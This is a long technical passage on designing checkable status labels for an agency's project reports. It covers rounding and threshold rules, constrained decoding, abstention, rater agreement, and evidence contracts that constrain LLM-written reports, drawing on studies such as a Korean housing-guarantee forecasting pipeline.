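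Status labels that can be checked still leave out detail. A project seven months late and one three years late are both labelled "off track". Two projects with delay risks of 29.9% and 30.1% get different labels, although their risks are almost the same. The report should therefore print each label next to the figure that determined it.

### Rules for a list of labels

Exactly one label should apply in every case. The agency's rule list ensures this, since software stops at the first rule that fits and the last rule covers whatever remains. But the last rule assigns "on track", so any project the earlier rules fail to catch gets that label. If a schedule has no forecast completion date, a lot of software will treat "more than six months late" as false, and the project may be labeled "on track" because the date is missing. The agency should list every record the labels depend on and check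 for missing ones before applying the rules.

The list has another gap, which is that none of its rules mentions money. A project that had spent 108% of its budget could be "on track", although the auditor's tests with changed records expected a worse status. Version 2 of the scheme might look like this, with the tests applied from the top:

| Label | Test | What the label does not mean |
|---|---|---|
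| Insufficient evidence | The ledger, the forecast completion date, the delay forecast, or an inspection note from the last 90 days is missing | That the project is in trouble |
| Off track | Forecast completion is more than 183 days after the approved deadline, or spending is above 100.00% of the approved budget | That the project can't recover |
| At risk | The forecast risk of further delay is above 30.00% | That a delay has already happened |
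| On track | All the records are present and no test above fits | That someone has checked the quality of the work |

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) defines terms with a column like the last one. The column is worth including because readers easily take a label to mean more than its test establishes.

The tests use days and decimals so that two people with the same records get the same answer. "Six months" after 31 August could be 28 February or 3 March, depending on the counting method.

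The agency should fix the thresholds before it sees the projects. Otherwise someone with a project at 31% can argue for a threshold of 32% to change that project's status. Anyone who wants to change the 30% threshold later should have to show that the consequences of errors used to set it have changed.

"Insufficient evidence" needs its own label because a missing record doesn't show that a project is doing well or badly. Fact-checking research has the same convention, and *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (2026) cites earlier work for keeping a lack of evidence separate from both "true" and "false". Without this label, an officer with no inspection note has to guess, and readers can't tell her guess from a finding.

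Each report should also include the version number of the scheme. If the agency lowers the risk threshold from 30% to 25% in July, the number of "at risk" projects will rise even though no project has changed. For the first quarter under a new version, the agency can label every project under both the old and new versions and publish both totals.

### How financial auditors do it

Financial auditors have worked with a closed list for decades. Under international auditing standards, an auditor who finds that a company's accounts are fairly presented in all material respects gives an unmodified opinion. Otherwise the opinion depends on what went wrong and how far it reaches:

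| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

"Material" roughly means large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts, and "pervasive" means the problem isn't confined to a few items or is fundamental to the accounts as a whole. Exactly one of the four opinions applies in every case, but a qualified opinion can mean either that the auditor found an error or that she couldn't check. Auditors make up for this by explaining the basis for the opinion in a separate section of their report.

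The agency's scheme distinguishes missing evidence from evidence of a problem more clearly than financial auditing does. It is also cruder, because one missing inspection note makes the whole project "insufficient evidence", whereas a financial auditor might qualify her opinion on that point and vouch for the rest. The agency's thresholds are numbers, so auditors can easily agree on whether a figure is above 30%, but "pervasive" requires professional judgement, and two competent auditors can disagree about whether it applies.

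### A rule or a model's judgement

The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, makes the same distinction in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), separating rules-based components, such as calculators and validators, from language models. A rules-based component applies logic that someone wrote beforehand. The guidance lists five possible faults in a language model's output: invented information, omitted information, distorted information, bad reasoning, and self-contradiction.

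The auditor can check a label that a rule assigned by recomputing it once. If a language model assigned the label, she needs to run the model repeatedly, and even a label that stays the same across runs may be wrong. But a rule can only use what the data fields contain, while a model can also read an inspector's notes. For example, an inspector may write that "the north abutment has moved since March", a fact that no field in the ledger or the schedule will hold.

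A vague instruction makes the model's judgement worse. In one of the Financial Reporting Council's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one by one and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable. The agency would run the same risk if it asked a model to grade budget, schedule and inspections separately and then choose a status, because a single missing permit might be causing problems in all three.

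The model can record a structural concern as "yes", "no" or "unclear", along with the sentence it relied on. The rule can use that finding once an officer has checked it.

### Thresholds and rounding

Even a simple rule can produce a label that seems to contradict the report it appears in. Suppose the agency adds a line that compares the delay forecast with last quarter's and labels it "worse", "better" or "no change". Any change of less than 3.00 percentage points is labelled "no change".

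Last quarter's forecast was 20.00% and this quarter's is 22.996%. The rise is 2.996 points, so the software labels it "no change". But the report prints forecasts to two decimal places, so a director who subtracts 20.00% from 23.00% gets 3.00 points and concludes that the label is wrong. Both calculations are correct, but nobody specified whether the rule compares rounded or unrounded forecasts.

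If the rule compares the unrounded numbers, the threshold is exact, but readers can't check the label unless the report prints more digits or the difference itself. If the rule compares the printed numbers, readers can check the label from the page, but the threshold becomes slightly looser. For example, forecasts of 20.004% and 22.996% print as 20.00% and 23.00%, so a rise of 2.992 points would count as 3 points. The printed numbers are the better choice for a one-page report, since no sensible decision depends on 0.008 of a point.

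A complete rounding rule also has to settle several smaller matters:

- **Ties:** 22.985 becomes 22.99 if halves round up, but 22.98 if they round to the nearest even digit, which is the default in some software.
- **Rounding twice:** 22.9949 rounds directly to 22.99. If one program first rounds it to 22.995 and another rounds halves up, it becomes 23.00.
- **The boundary:** "at least 3.00" includes 3.00 and "more than 3.00" doesn't.
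- **The unit:** a rise from 20% to 23% is 3 percentage points, but it is also a 15% increase.
- **Storage:** most software stores fractions in binary, which can't represent 0.40 or 0.43 exactly. The usual format gives a result for 0.43 minus 0.40 that is very slightly less than its own value for 0.03, so a true rise of 3.00 points would count as "no change". Storing hundredths of a point as whole numbers avoids this, because 4,300 minus 4,000 is exactly 300.

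The auditor can test all of this in a few minutes by running the rule on a missing value and on values just below, at and just above each threshold.

### Output schemas and constrained decoding

When a language model chooses a label or fills in a finding such as "structural concern", the agency can restrict what it writes with an output schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted output. For instance, the schema might define a field called "status" with four allowed values. Developers usually write these schemas for JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values.

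Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Before each token, software works out which tokens the schema still allows, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as:

$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{\sum_{s \in V_C} P(s)}$$

Here $P(s_t)$ is the model's own probability for the next token given the text so far, $V_C$ is the set of tokens allowed at that point, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other.

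The result is always a permitted label, but the procedure can change which label is most likely. Suppose the model's next token would be "at" with probability 0.5, "on" with 0.3, and something forbidden with 0.2. After "at" it would write "risk" with probability 0.4 and "least" with 0.6, as in "at least three weeks late". After "on" it would always write "track". Without the constraint, the model writes "on track" in 30% of runs and "at risk" in 20%. With the constraint, it starts with "at" in 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of runs and can then only write "risk". It therefore writes "at risk" in 62.5% of runs and "on track" in 37.5%.

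*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this method myopic because it takes only the next token into account. Comparing complete outputs would preserve the model's original probabilities, here 60% for "on track" and 40% for "at risk", but this is hard to compute for long texts. With only four short labels, the agency could do the comparison itself if the provider supplies token probabilities.

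The constraint also prevents the model from reporting a problem that the labels don't cover. A model that would have written "the ledger is missing" has to pick a label instead, and if the list has no "insufficient evidence", its choice will be misleading. Test scores can hide such guesses. *ClaimDB* (2026) notes that a model forced to choose among three labels gets about 33% right by guessing at random.

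#### Valid and wrong

A value can satisfy a schema and still be false. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. Nearly all the outputs satisfied the schema, but the best model got 83.0% of the individual values exactly right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents, and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". The researchers' company had its own model in the ranking, but it didn't come first.

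In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a small model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, but enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. When one request asked for a 30-minute meeting, the model wrote a valid entry for 180 minutes. Ray recommends reporting the rate of valid but wrong outputs separately, because a system that only checks validity would accept them all.

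Even structured-output modes do not always produce valid output. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well models fill in long, complicated schemas from documents. Turning on the providers' structured-output modes lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. For one schema with 369 fields, the models never produced a valid output, with or without those modes. That schema is far larger than a status field with four values.

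#### Whether format constraints make answers worse

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format makes a model less accurate and, if so, which part of the process causes the loss. In Ray's main test, on very small models, enforcing a schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, one of the three models became more accurate, because it wrote so much broken JSON without the constraint.

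Lee and colleagues separately tested the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it. On six open-weight models, asking for a format in the instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Nearly all the statistically significant losses appeared before any enforcement. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Open-weight models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then formatted the answer.

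Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that enforcement can't reduce accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same and the schema allows the right answer. Removing forbidden tokens then raises the probability of every permitted answer, including the correct one. In the example above, "on track" rose from 30% to 37.5% even though it was no longer the most likely answer. Their experiments on eleven open models were consistent with the proof, and restricting the answer to plausible values, such as exactly four letters, improved accuracy by up to 17.4%.

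The latest measurements suggest the opposite. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports that asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy result), and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

These results are consistent with the proof because the proof assumes that the reasoning stays fixed. Enforcing the format while the model works out its answer, too, can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that accuracy may then rise or fall. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong form as wrong. Ray's calendar entries were valid in both modes, so the enforced schema may have prevented the model from writing something harmless, such as a different order of fields.

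The agency should therefore let the model analyse the records in free text and enforce the schema only on the final label. It should then run its fixed test bundles with and without enforcement, because a loss of 25 points on one model and 1 on another varies too much to generalise. These tests mostly used small or mid-size models with simple schemas, and the commercial results suggest that a large rented model would lose less. Enforcement slowed the models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 in the November tests, so speed is a minor concern.

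### Abstention

A model abstains when it declines to choose a label. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should abstain, given the costs of an error and of abstaining. If a wrong label costs the agency 1,200 on average and an officer's review costs 60, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

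Coverage is the share of cases the model labels, and risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. Suppose a model labels all 6,000 projects and gets 600 wrong, a risk of 10%. The agency then sends officers the 1,200 least certain cases, which include 360 of the errors. Coverage falls to 80%, and 240 errors remain in 4,800 labels, a risk of 5%. The officers also review 840 cases that the model had labeled correctly.

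A single score isn't enough to compare systems that abstain at different rates. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models. One attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of its answers right, while the other attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The second model gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and it might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. A fair comparison sets both systems to the same coverage (the share of questions they attempt) and then compares their risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

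Models are not good at abstaining unaided. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites studies in which large models tended to answer wrongly when given insufficient material, and in which a model's stated confidence was unreliable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested three models on requests that none of the available functions could handle. Qwen3-8B correctly declined 91.5% of them and Mistral-7B only 46.0%, although the two were about equally accurate when a function did apply.

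Developers can train a model to abstain, but the share of questions it answers is then hard to change. Zhang and colleagues compared this training with withholding the original model's answers when their confidence score fell below a threshold, with both methods answering the same share of questions. When the score was the model's own probability for its answer, about 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When the score measured how far several sampled answers agreed in meaning, about 85% were wrong, which matched the model trained to abstain. The questions were factual ones with short answers, so the percentages won't carry over to project labels. Still, the agency can sample a rented model several times without the provider's help, and it can change the threshold whenever officers have more or less time.

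The agency should keep the label "insufficient evidence" separate from a model's uncertainty. The label describes the project's records, and a rule can assign it by checking which are missing. If a model is unsure about a project with complete records, an officer should choose one of the other labels.

Readers should not treat an abstention as a hint about the answer. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), a system marked 6 of 95 claims "uncertain", and 3 of those turned out to be true and 3 false. Six cases are weak evidence, and the pattern could differ at the agency. An office with a failing project has a reason to send its inspection note late, because "insufficient evidence" looks better than "off track". The audit unit should follow up on projects marked "insufficient evidence" and count how many turn out badly.

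### Measuring whether two raters agree

If the written tests are clear, two people with the same records should choose the same label. The agency can check this by having two officers label 100 projects separately. Suppose they use only two of the labels:

| | Second officer: on track | Second officer: at risk |
|---|---|---|
| First officer: on track | 85 | 5 |
| First officer: at risk | 5 | 5 |

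They agree on 90 projects, which sounds good. But both officers chose "on track" for 90% of projects, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.9 × 0.9 for "on track" plus 0.1 × 0.1 for "at risk", or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance.

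The results for "at risk" are more worrying. Each officer used that label ten times, and the other agreed in only five of those cases. Directors act on "at risk" labels, so the relevant figure for them is 50%, not 90%. That estimate is rough, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 24% to 76%, so the agency should repeat the exercise with more projects that at least one officer considers risky.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each label is. If both officers had said "on track" for 45 projects and "at risk" for 45, with the same ten disagreements, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. A fixed pass mark for kappa is therefore a bad idea. The agency should publish the whole table, and the officers should go through the ten disputed projects to find the wording that misled them.

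The officers mustn't see each other's labels, or the model's. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports two checks of a program that sorts errors into categories. In the first, the author labelled errors with the program's label on the screen, which the paper calls a consistency check and not independent validation. In the second, he labelled 100 more with the program's label hidden. The gap between the two results suggested that seeing the label had influenced him. In 18 of the 100 cases he also couldn't confirm by eye that a text was too long, so the written test for a label has to be one that a human rater can carry out.

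### Labels for 56,198 web pages

Möller's audit applied a closed list of statuses on a much larger scale, to 56,198 pages from 84 websites and sub-sites of German statutory health insurers. Fixed rules screened the pages first, a cheap language model sorted the selected ones, and a model then did a more thorough review of those the earlier steps had flagged. Every page ended with one of two statuses, with 18,215 reviewed in depth and 37,983 classed as "lower priority".

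Neither state means that a page is correct. The in-depth reviews and their automatic checks produced 35,998 records of passages that might need attention, of which 21,452 went into a queue for case-by-case review. Möller insists that these are a workload, not a count of errors. Software found the quoted passage on the page for 31,347 of the records, but this does not show that the passage is wrong.

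"Lower priority" means only that a page fell below the threshold for in-depth review. Möller had another model check 300 of these pages, many of them from groups where problems were more likely. It flagged 100, including 42 as serious candidates for review. Because he oversampled those groups, the rate can't be applied to all 37,983 pages, but it is reason enough not to read "lower priority" as "no problem found". Outsiders can't check whether a page has the right status, because the prompts and thresholds are proprietary.

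Möller also compared two models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 182 flagged cases with three possible labels. They agreed on 138 (75.8%), with a kappa of 0.53. As with the two officers, the overall figure hides disagreement about the label that matters most. Claude marked eight cases as worth keeping for review; DeepSeek agreed on one of them and gave five the lowest label.

Möller warns that such agreement measures consistency, not correctness. Two models may have learned from the same texts and have similar cut-off dates, so both may approve a page that describes a benefit rule repealed last spring. Likewise, two models given the agency's incomplete ledger extract would agree on the bridge project's false 62%. Möller treats the 44 disagreements as cases for people to review, and doesn't treat the 138 agreements as settled.

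## Fixing the evidence before the model writes

A rule can set the status label before the language model writes, and the agency can set the other facts on the page in advance too. Software calculates the percentages, forecasts and comparisons and stores them in an evidence contract, a typed record of the facts the report may state. "Typed" means that each field accepts one kind of content, such as a percentage, a date or a label from a fixed list. The language model then only puts the recorded facts into sentences.

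Part of the contract for the bridge project might look like this:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 62% of budget (3.1 million of 5.0 million) | Ledger extract |
| Risk of further delay | 36% | Delay forecast |
| Status | At risk | Rule list, version 2 |
| Warning signs | Permit missing; first inspection six weeks late | Permit file and inspection notes |
| Caveat | The ledger leaves out invoices that nobody has entered yet | Standing note |

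If the draft puts spending at 26%, a program can find the mistake by comparing two numbers.

Several recent systems divide the work this way. *CIFQA* (2026) describes a system for financial questions in which ordinary code does all the arithmetic and the language model interprets the question and words the answer. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) argues that the output should leave out any number that nobody can trace to such a computation. *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* (2026) also bars the model from using causal language where the data support only an association. At the agency, the model could write that the permit is missing and the risk is 36%, but not that the missing permit is holding up the bridge.

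### A pipeline for Korean housing guarantees

*From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes a complete pipeline of this kind. Under a Korean lease called *jeonse*, a tenant pays the landlord a large deposit and should get it back when the lease ends. If the landlord defaults, the public Korea Housing & Urban Guarantee Corporation (HUG) repays the tenant and records an "accident". The pipeline forecasts next month's accident rate for each combination of region and housing type, then drafts a report for an analyst. The rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of guarantees completed that month.

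The forecaster is a Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural network for data recorded over time. It takes 25 months of history on 13 inputs, including lease prices, unemployment and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which here measures the guarantee burden against the value of the home. Training penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high. If $y$ is the actual rate and $\hat y$ the forecast, the penalty is:

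$$c^{\text{over}}(\hat y-y)_+ + \lambda\, c^{\text{under}}(y-\hat y)_+$$

Here $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise, the two $c$ terms are weights that the institution sets beforehand, and $\lambda$ is 3 in the version Kim and Hwang chose. With both weights at 1, a forecast 2 points too high gets a penalty of 2, and one 2 points too low gets a penalty of 6.

The network produces weights for the inputs and the months along with each forecast. The pipeline uses these weights to pick the "key drivers" and the "important period" for the report. Kim and Hwang don't treat the weights as causes, and the weights, like the attribution scores discussed earlier, may not show what produced the forecast.

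#### Finding similar past cases

The weights also help the pipeline find past cases. It puts them in a table $Z$ with one row per month, and compares this with the table $Z'$ for each earlier case, using a measure called Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(Z,Z')=\frac{\lVert \bar Z^{\top}\bar Z'\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \bar Z^{\top}\bar Z\rVert_F\,\lVert \bar Z'^{\top}\bar Z'\rVert_F}$$

$\bar Z$ is the table after subtracting each column's average, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The pipeline searches only cases an analyst could have known about at the time and labels the best matches "analogous cases". It separately selects "high-risk references", which are past cases with bad outcomes and enough guarantees, whether or not their weights are similar.

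CKA's score stays the same when the columns of one table are reordered, so a case in which the weight on LTV rose steadily can match one in which the weight on lease prices rose steadily. "Similar" here means only that the weights followed a similar pattern over time, which is probably less than an analyst would expect.

#### The contract, the slots and the checks

Software then fills in the eight fields of the contract. The values below come from the paper's published example:

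| Field | What it holds | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Next month's accident rate | 23.71% |
| Baseline | Average rate over the last three months | 32.92% |
| Direction | "Up", "Down" or "Flat" | "Down" |
| Drivers | Inputs picked out by the weights | A leading economic index, LTV and lease prices |
| Periods | Months picked out by the weights | The point when LTV stood at 88.67% |
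| Analogous cases | Past cases with similar weights | Row houses in Incheon, July 2024 |
| High-risk references | Past cases with bad outcomes | Row houses in Incheon, June 2024 |
| Caveats | Counts behind the rates and warnings about small samples | Not printed |

A report plan specifies which of these fields may appear in each slot. The slots are the overall judgement, the size of the forecast, the comparison with the baseline, the drivers, the timing, the analogous cases, the high-risk references and the caveats. The instructions limit the report to five paragraphs, require the direction label in the first and last sentences, and forbid the model from recalculating that label. But the model still writes all the text, including the numbers, and has the raw data in its context, so nothing forces it to follow the plan.

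A program therefore compares the draft with the contract. It looks for a wrong direction label, wrong or missing numbers, figures attached to the wrong period, wrong units and leftover instructions. For example, 51 accidents among 1,781 guarantees is a rate of 2.86%, so a draft that gives 0.0286% has a unit error. These checks are deterministic, so the same draft always gets the same result. The search for unsupported claims also uses a "judge", which the paper doesn't identify.

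A failed check only flags the draft. The analyst then reads it, decides whether to accept, revise or reject it, and makes the final judgement about the risk.

### Why "Down" didn't close the review

The published example uses synthetic figures for multi-family housing in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, in September 2024. The forecast of 23.71% is 9.21 percentage points below the baseline of 32.92%. The rule gives "Up" for a difference of at least +3.00 points, "Down" for −3.00 or lower, and "Flat" for anything in between, so the label is "Down".

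The label only compares the forecast with the last three months. A rate of 23.71% still means nearly one guarantee in four ends in an accident, whereas Financial News (2026) puts the real national rate at about 1% between May and July 2026. In the example, LTV also rose from 70.67% to 87.38% over the period, and the lease price index fell from 103.45 to 99.24. An analyst who closed the review because of the label would have stopped watching a segment that was still very risky and had weaker collateral than before.

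The South Korean government made a similar mistake with real figures. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, HUG asked the land ministry 16 times between September 2020 and February 2022 to lower the limit on guarantees. In October 2021 the ministry judged the risk manageable because the overall accident rate was falling. State auditors later estimated that cutting the maximum LTV from 100% to 90% at that point would have prevented accidents worth about 3.9 trillion won. A contract can guard against this misreading by requiring any report that gives the label, the rate itself or a normal rate to give all three.

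The model's draft passed the audit with at least one small discrepancy. It puts LTV 1.30 points below its peak of 88.67%, but the difference between 88.67 and the LTV of 87.38 is 1.29. Rounding may explain this, or the model may have done the subtraction itself. The published contract has no field for this figure, so the program may have had nothing to compare it with. A discrepancy of 0.01 points is harmless, but a larger error in the same place could also have passed.

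The choice of past cases is more questionable. LTV rose in Gyeonggi but fell from 86.22% to 75.67% in the "closest" analogous case. The search can produce such a match because it compares the forecaster's weights, not the figures themselves. The high-risk reference is for the same region and housing type one month earlier, so the two histories overlap almost completely. The contract nevertheless presents them as different kinds of evidence.

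### How much the contract helped

HUG's records are confidential, so Kim and Hwang made synthetic ones with the same structure and similar ranges. From a pool of 374 they picked 24 cases that varied in risk, size and difficulty. Eight language models, from GPT-4o to small models that an institution can run on its own machines, had four tasks for each case: name the main driver, name the key period, work out the direction, and write the full report. The models received the evidence in up to three forms:

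- **Raw data:** the history, the forecast and the past cases, with little organisation.
- **Evidence card:** the raw data plus the contract.
- **Structured draft:** the raw data, the contract and the plan of slots, for the full report only.

This produced 1,728 answers. Across the four tasks, the mean score rose from 5.82 out of 10 with raw data to 6.71 with the evidence card. Every model improved, but the four weakest accounted for about five-sixths of the gain. GPT-4o rose from 8.56 to 8.77, and a local version of EXAONE from 2.15 to 4.09. An agency that rents a leading model of late 2026 may therefore gain little on this measure.

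The scores are also hard to interpret because the paper never says who or what assigned them, even in the appendix that defines the seven criteria and a separate overall mark. A language model may have done some of the scoring, and Kim and Hwang themselves cite research on the biases of models used as judges.

The results for the full report are better evidence, because fixed rules produced them. They show the percentage of reports that passed each check:

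| Check | Raw data | Evidence card | Structured draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the top driver | 90.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Mentions the key period | 21.9 | 62.0 | 90.6 |
| Gives the correct direction values | 70.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Handles the high-risk reference correctly | 77.1 | 86.5 | 91.7 |

The large rise for the key period is partly due to the test's design. With raw data, a model had to guess which period the forecaster's weights identified, while the evidence card included that information. The direction values are a fairer comparison because the raw data already contained the inputs for them. Even with the plan of slots, about 18 of the 192 reports left out the key period and 16 mishandled the high-risk reference.

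### What the forecasting results show

Even a report that follows its contract perfectly will repeat any mistake in the forecast, so the forecaster needs its own test. Kim and Hwang tested forecasters on 246 real observations kept out of training. More than half had an accident rate of zero. The 25 extreme cases had rates of about 6.9% or more, and a forecaster counted as finding one if its forecast also reached that level.

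The comparison included an LSTM (an older neural network for sequences), DLinear (a simple linear model) and LightGBM (which combines decision trees):

| Forecaster | Training goal | Average error, in points | Extreme cases found, of 25 | Forecasts above the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Low average error | 2.7 | 2 | 65.9% |
| DLinear | Low average error | 3.9 | 11 | 64.2% |
| LightGBM | Low average error | 3.6 | 9 | 74.0% |
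| TFT | Low average error | 2.9 | 4 | 31.7% |
| TFT | Low squared error | 3.4 | 10 | 50.0% |
| TFT, chosen version | Penalty with λ = 3 | 4.1 | 14 | 59.8% |
| TFT | Penalty with λ = 5 | 6.8 | 15 | 82.1% |
| TFT | Penalty with λ = 10 | 10.3 | 22 | 91.5% |

The chosen version found 14 extreme cases and the LSTM found only 2, but the chosen version had a higher average error. An institution that loses more from a missed warning than from a needless review might reasonably accept the higher error.

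Kim and Hwang gave the chosen version a different training goal from its rivals, so these figures don't show that a partly transparent forecaster beats opaque ones. When they trained the same TFT for low average error, it found 4 extreme cases, fewer than DLinear or LightGBM, but it found 22 when they set $\lambda$ to 10. The training goal alone can therefore produce differences as large as the one between the chosen version and the LSTM. Testing whether the structure helps would require training every model with the same penalty.

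The paper doesn't count false alarms either, and a forecaster that always predicted 50% would find all 25 extreme cases. The last column isn't a count of false alarms, since it also includes forecasts that were only slightly too high. The paper also gives each forecaster a regret score, which applies the penalty formula to errors in both directions. On that score, the chosen version tied with DLinear for worst of the six forecasters in the main comparison, and the LSTM was best.

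Kim and Hwang also justify choosing $\lambda=3$ by its results on these same test cases, which probably makes it look better than it would on new ones. With only 25 extreme cases, the 95% Wilson interval for finding 14 is 37% to 73%, which includes DLinear's rate of 44% (11 found).

### What practitioners thought

Kim and Hwang then showed one sample report to 51 people who worked in guarantee review, accident management, planning, data and related jobs. On a five-point scale, 88.2% agreed that it was helpful overall, 90.2% agreed that it was easy to check, and 90.2% supported a pilot. The lowest rating, an average of 3.78, was for whether the report helped them detect errors or overstatements, and 62.7% agreed that it did.

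Similar past cases were the most popular part of the report, chosen by 49.0%. But 37.3% wanted someone to check that those cases were relevant, which seems wise because LTV moved in opposite directions in the example.

The survey had no control group, and respondents gave opinions about one report outside their live work. The paper reports no test of whether they could find planted errors. Kim also works for HUG, the institution the system is meant to serve, though the paper states that it doesn't represent HUG's position. An agency could learn more by giving half its officers contract-based drafts and the other half ordinary ones, planting the same errors in both, and counting how many each group finds.

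### Letting software print the facts

In Kim and Hwang's pipeline, the model can still mistype a number. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reporting statistical results that prevents this. Software records each finding's source, numbers and direction, along with the strongest wording the evidence allows. The software then prints the numbers and direction labels, and the language model writes only the text that connects them.

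An entry can also keep together numbers that would mislead if reported separately. In one analysis of brain scans, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight participants. Only 8 still differed after the researchers adjusted for body mass index, the measure they had used to define the two groups. A report that gave only the first number would be accurate, but it would suggest an effect that almost disappeared after the adjustment. The entry holds both numbers, limits the wording to "cautious" and forbids the phrase "independent obesity effect".

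Fan and colleagues compared this design with a template in which software prints the text but the language model chooses the values for the slots. They ran each system repeatedly on the same data and measured how much the numbers in the reports overlapped. The overlap was 32.3% when a model wrote freely, 61.1% with the template and 98.5% with the fixed entries. A template alone therefore doesn't determine what a report contains if the model chooses the values. A typical report also took less time with the fixed entries, at 77 seconds compared with 112 for free writing.

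In a second test, on summaries of clinical trials, a reviewer who didn't know which system had written each report looked for reversed results, such as an increase where the trial found a decrease. Among reports with a clear direction, 14.3% of those written with the template were reversed, compared with none of those written with fixed entries. The test suited the new design because its software copied the right direction from the data, and because the researchers left out trials that found no significant difference.

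If software printed 30 of the 40 claims on each of the agency's pages, 180,000 of the 240,000 claims a year would match the contract automatically. The audit unit could check the code and data behind those claims and spend more of its time on the other 60,000.

### Rules for matching numbers

Some institutions will still let the model write the numbers. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* explains why instructions and citations aren't enough. A model may not follow an instruction to use only the supplied data, and a citation doesn't prove that the source contains the number in the text.

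Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that the model tag each number with the identifier of an entry in the supplied data. A separate program then looks up the entry and compares its value with the number in the text. Depending on the rule the institution has chosen, the number must match exactly, match after rounding, give the same value in another form ("3.1 million" for 3,100,000), or be close to the value and come with a word like "about". A number without a tag counts as unverified even if it is right.

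In Solatorio's demonstration, the source gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The program flagged the figure because its rule required an exact match. A rule that rounded to two decimals before comparing would have accepted 5.69%, but one that rounded to whole numbers would also have accepted 6%. Rounding to whole numbers would be too coarse for delay forecasts near the agency's 30% threshold.

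The method doesn't yet cover numbers the model derives from other numbers. The ledger contains 3.1 million and 5.0 million but not 62%, so software has to calculate the 62% and store it as its own entry. The program checks only the number, not the sentence around it. "Contractors have finished 62% of the building work" would pass if the model tagged the 62% with the entry for spending. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a draft reversed a trial's result but reused the right numbers, and FActScore, an automatic measure of factual support, gave it a perfect score.

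Number checks can also create a lot of needless work. Fan and colleagues' program raised 181 flags on 800 clinical reports with fixed entries, and none of them marked an invented result. At that rate, the agency's 6,000 reports would produce about 1,360 false flags a year. The same check was much more worthwhile on reports a model had written freely, where 47 of 213 flags marked invented results.

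### Errors that a contract lets through

If the contract is wrong, a draft that follows it faithfully will repeat the error and pass every check, as the bridge report's spending figure of 62% would. The director would know from the standing caveat about unentered invoices that the figure may be too low, but not that spending is really 70%.

A value can also change because someone measured it differently. *서울시, 국토부와 손 맞잡고 '청년안심주택 보증보험 문제' 해결 나선다* (2025), a press release from the Seoul Metropolitan Government, reports concerns about appraisals of some rental housing in the city, which reportedly came out 15% to 20% lower once HUG commissioned them instead of the rental operator. A home's LTV would then rise from 80% to between 94% and 100%, with no change to the building or the debt. If a contract stored only the LTV, this would look like a sudden rise in risk. Each entry should therefore also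 record the source and the method, and software should flag any change in either.

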